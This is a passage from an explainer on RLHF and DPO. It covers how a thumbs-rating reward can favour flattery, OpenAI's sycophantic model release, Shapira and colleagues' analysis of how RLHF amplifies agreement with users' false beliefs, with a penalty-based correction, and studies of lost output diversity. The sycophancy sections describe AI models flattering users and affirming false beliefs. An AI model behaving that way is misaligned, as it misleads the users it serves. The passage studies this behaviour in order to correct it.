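Adding a second reward signal can weaken the effect of the first. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. With the primary signal alone and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of honesty over flattery by about 22,000. If the developer averages the two signals equally, honesty leads by only 0.25 points, and the factor falls to about 12. The honest response still earns the higher combined reward, but the best policy will still prefer flattery if the reference policy prefers it by more than about 12 to 1.

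OpenAI's tests of the model before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. A trial that measures users' approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it shares any bias in the users' ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

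The incident doesn't show which, if any, of RLHF's assumptions failed. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination. A thumbs rating judges one response rather than comparing two, so the Bradley–Terry model may not have been involved. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned the ratings into a reward or whether it used a KL penalty.

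Biased ratings or a weak KL penalty could explain the result. A single score may also have represented users badly. OpenAI said in its first statement that one default personality can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Telling these explanations apart would require retraining the same model, changing one factor at a time.

### How a bias in the labels grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that don't.

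Suppose the reference policy agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. The formula for the best policy then gives a new probability of agreement,

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

For example, suppose that 62% of labellers prefer any agreeing response to any correcting one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1. At the lower β, a mild bias in the labels becomes an almost total bias in the policy, through the same exaggeration that causes preference collapse.

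Shapira and colleagues argue that a reference policy largely avoids this effect if it is confident of the facts and so almost never agrees with a false belief. But this protection is weak when β is small. With the same reward gap and β = 0.1, a policy that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

The average reward of each group is enough to predict the direction of the change when β is large, but a few very high rewards can matter more when β is small. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of the correcting responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 2. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 62% of the time at β = 1 but almost never at β = 0.1. A stronger KL penalty can therefore make a model more sycophantic, although it had the opposite effect in the previous example.

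Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the labels by taking the log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, and averaging them over pairs from the reference policy. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, this average equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. In that case, a positive value means that training with a large β will increase agreement.

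Agreeing responses can win most comparisons even when their average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat any correcting response 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the 10% lose almost every time.

### When the diagnosis fails

The reward can fail to reflect the labels if Bradley–Terry is false. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Labellers prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle.

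The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mainly because b beats d by such a wide margin. But no scores can reproduce the cycle, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are on average 0.07 lower for the agreeing responses. The reference policy in the example agrees 60% of the time. With the fitted rewards and β = 0.1, the best policy agrees only 33% of the time, although an increase seemed likely from the labels.

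The diagnosis remains reliable if the bias is large compared with the misfit. Let ε be the average error of the fitted preference probabilities on pairs that contain one response of each kind, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities on these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the agreeing responses have the higher average reward whenever the average log-odds exceed

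ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With an average error of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, equivalent to a 64% preference for agreement. A bias below this threshold might be real but have no predictable effect on the policy.

### Correcting the reward

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

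λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the 62% example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected RLHF policy.

This result holds for any fitted reward, so the correction still works when the Bradley–Terry model is false and the diagnosis from labels fails. The correction does not reduce sycophancy already present in the reference policy. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that controls the average rate of agreement. They tested neither version, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement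 made best-of-n sampling less sycophantic.

Their experiments tested the diagnosis instead. For each of several thousand factual questions that included pressure from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

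This supports the predicted direction of the effect. The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, so the reward models may have reacted partly to differences in style.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Someone who holds a false belief may consider a response that confirms it more accurate, while an independent labeller might not share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so they would be especially prone to the bias if the conjecture is right.

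### The same argument for DPO

Shapira and colleagues analyse the best policy for the RLHF objective, assuming unlimited labels and an unrestricted reward. Azar and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy whether or not Bradley–Terry is true. The amplification condition, the diagnosis from labels and the counterexample therefore also apply to DPO, with its implicit reward in place of the reward model. With limited data or a restricted policy, the two methods may amplify the same bias to different degrees.

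The correction needs a different form, since DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise, and let h be the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Substituting the corrected reward into the derivation of DPO gives the loss

−log σ( h + λ(A(w) − A(l)) ).

In the 62% example, λ = 0.5 accounts for the labellers' entire preference for agreement, so the loss is lowest when h is zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds.

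A developer could estimate λ by first training with standard DPO. At the optimum, m₁/m₀ is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of agreement. If agreement rises from 20% to 97.4% at β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, which gives λ = 0.5. This follows from the algebra but would still need testing on real models, which may stop well short of the optimum.

### Measured loss of diversity

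In theory, RLHF and DPO should also lose the same amount of variety if they reach their shared optimum. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared the two methods by training Llama-3.1-8B on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then having it write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. They scored variety by how much the summaries of the same text differed in meaning.

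On news articles, the model scored 0.46 for variety after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.24 after DPO, 0.21 after PPO and 0.35 after GRPO. All three methods reduced variety, but PPO and GRPO, both reinforcement-learning algorithms, differed from each other far more than PPO did from DPO. The choice between RLHF and DPO therefore seems to matter less here than how the developer carries out RLHF. The comparison doesn't show how the scores would differ if all the models had moved equally far from the reference policy.

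The training data also matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the models' outputs, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
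|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model. The Think model had already lost most of its variety by imitating just two other models, so DPO had less to remove. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety from broader data, which DPO then removed.

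The reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty, yet it slightly increased the Think model's variety on average, so dropping the penalty doesn't always make responses more uniform. But the effect depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this stage reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated the model's responses on the most common correct method. These results aren't a comparison of DPO with RLHF, because the reinforcement-learning stage used mainly checkable rewards and started from a model already trained with DPO.

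Less variety can also mean fewer bad responses. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only differences among responses that were good enough to use. For programming tasks, a program had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they gave different outputs on the same tests.

By this measure, preference-trained models produced more useful variety than pretrained or supervised models, even though their responses often looked more alike overall. Their working programs varied less, but there were enough of them to make up for it. For example, a model with 80 working programs out of 100 and 40 different behaviours offers more choices than a model with 20 working programs that all behave differently.

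Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning often had especially low variety by the usual measures. But they compared existing models, which differ in more than the training method. For Llama 2, for instance, they compared a DPO model from the Tülu 2 project with Meta's chat model, which Meta trained on different data.
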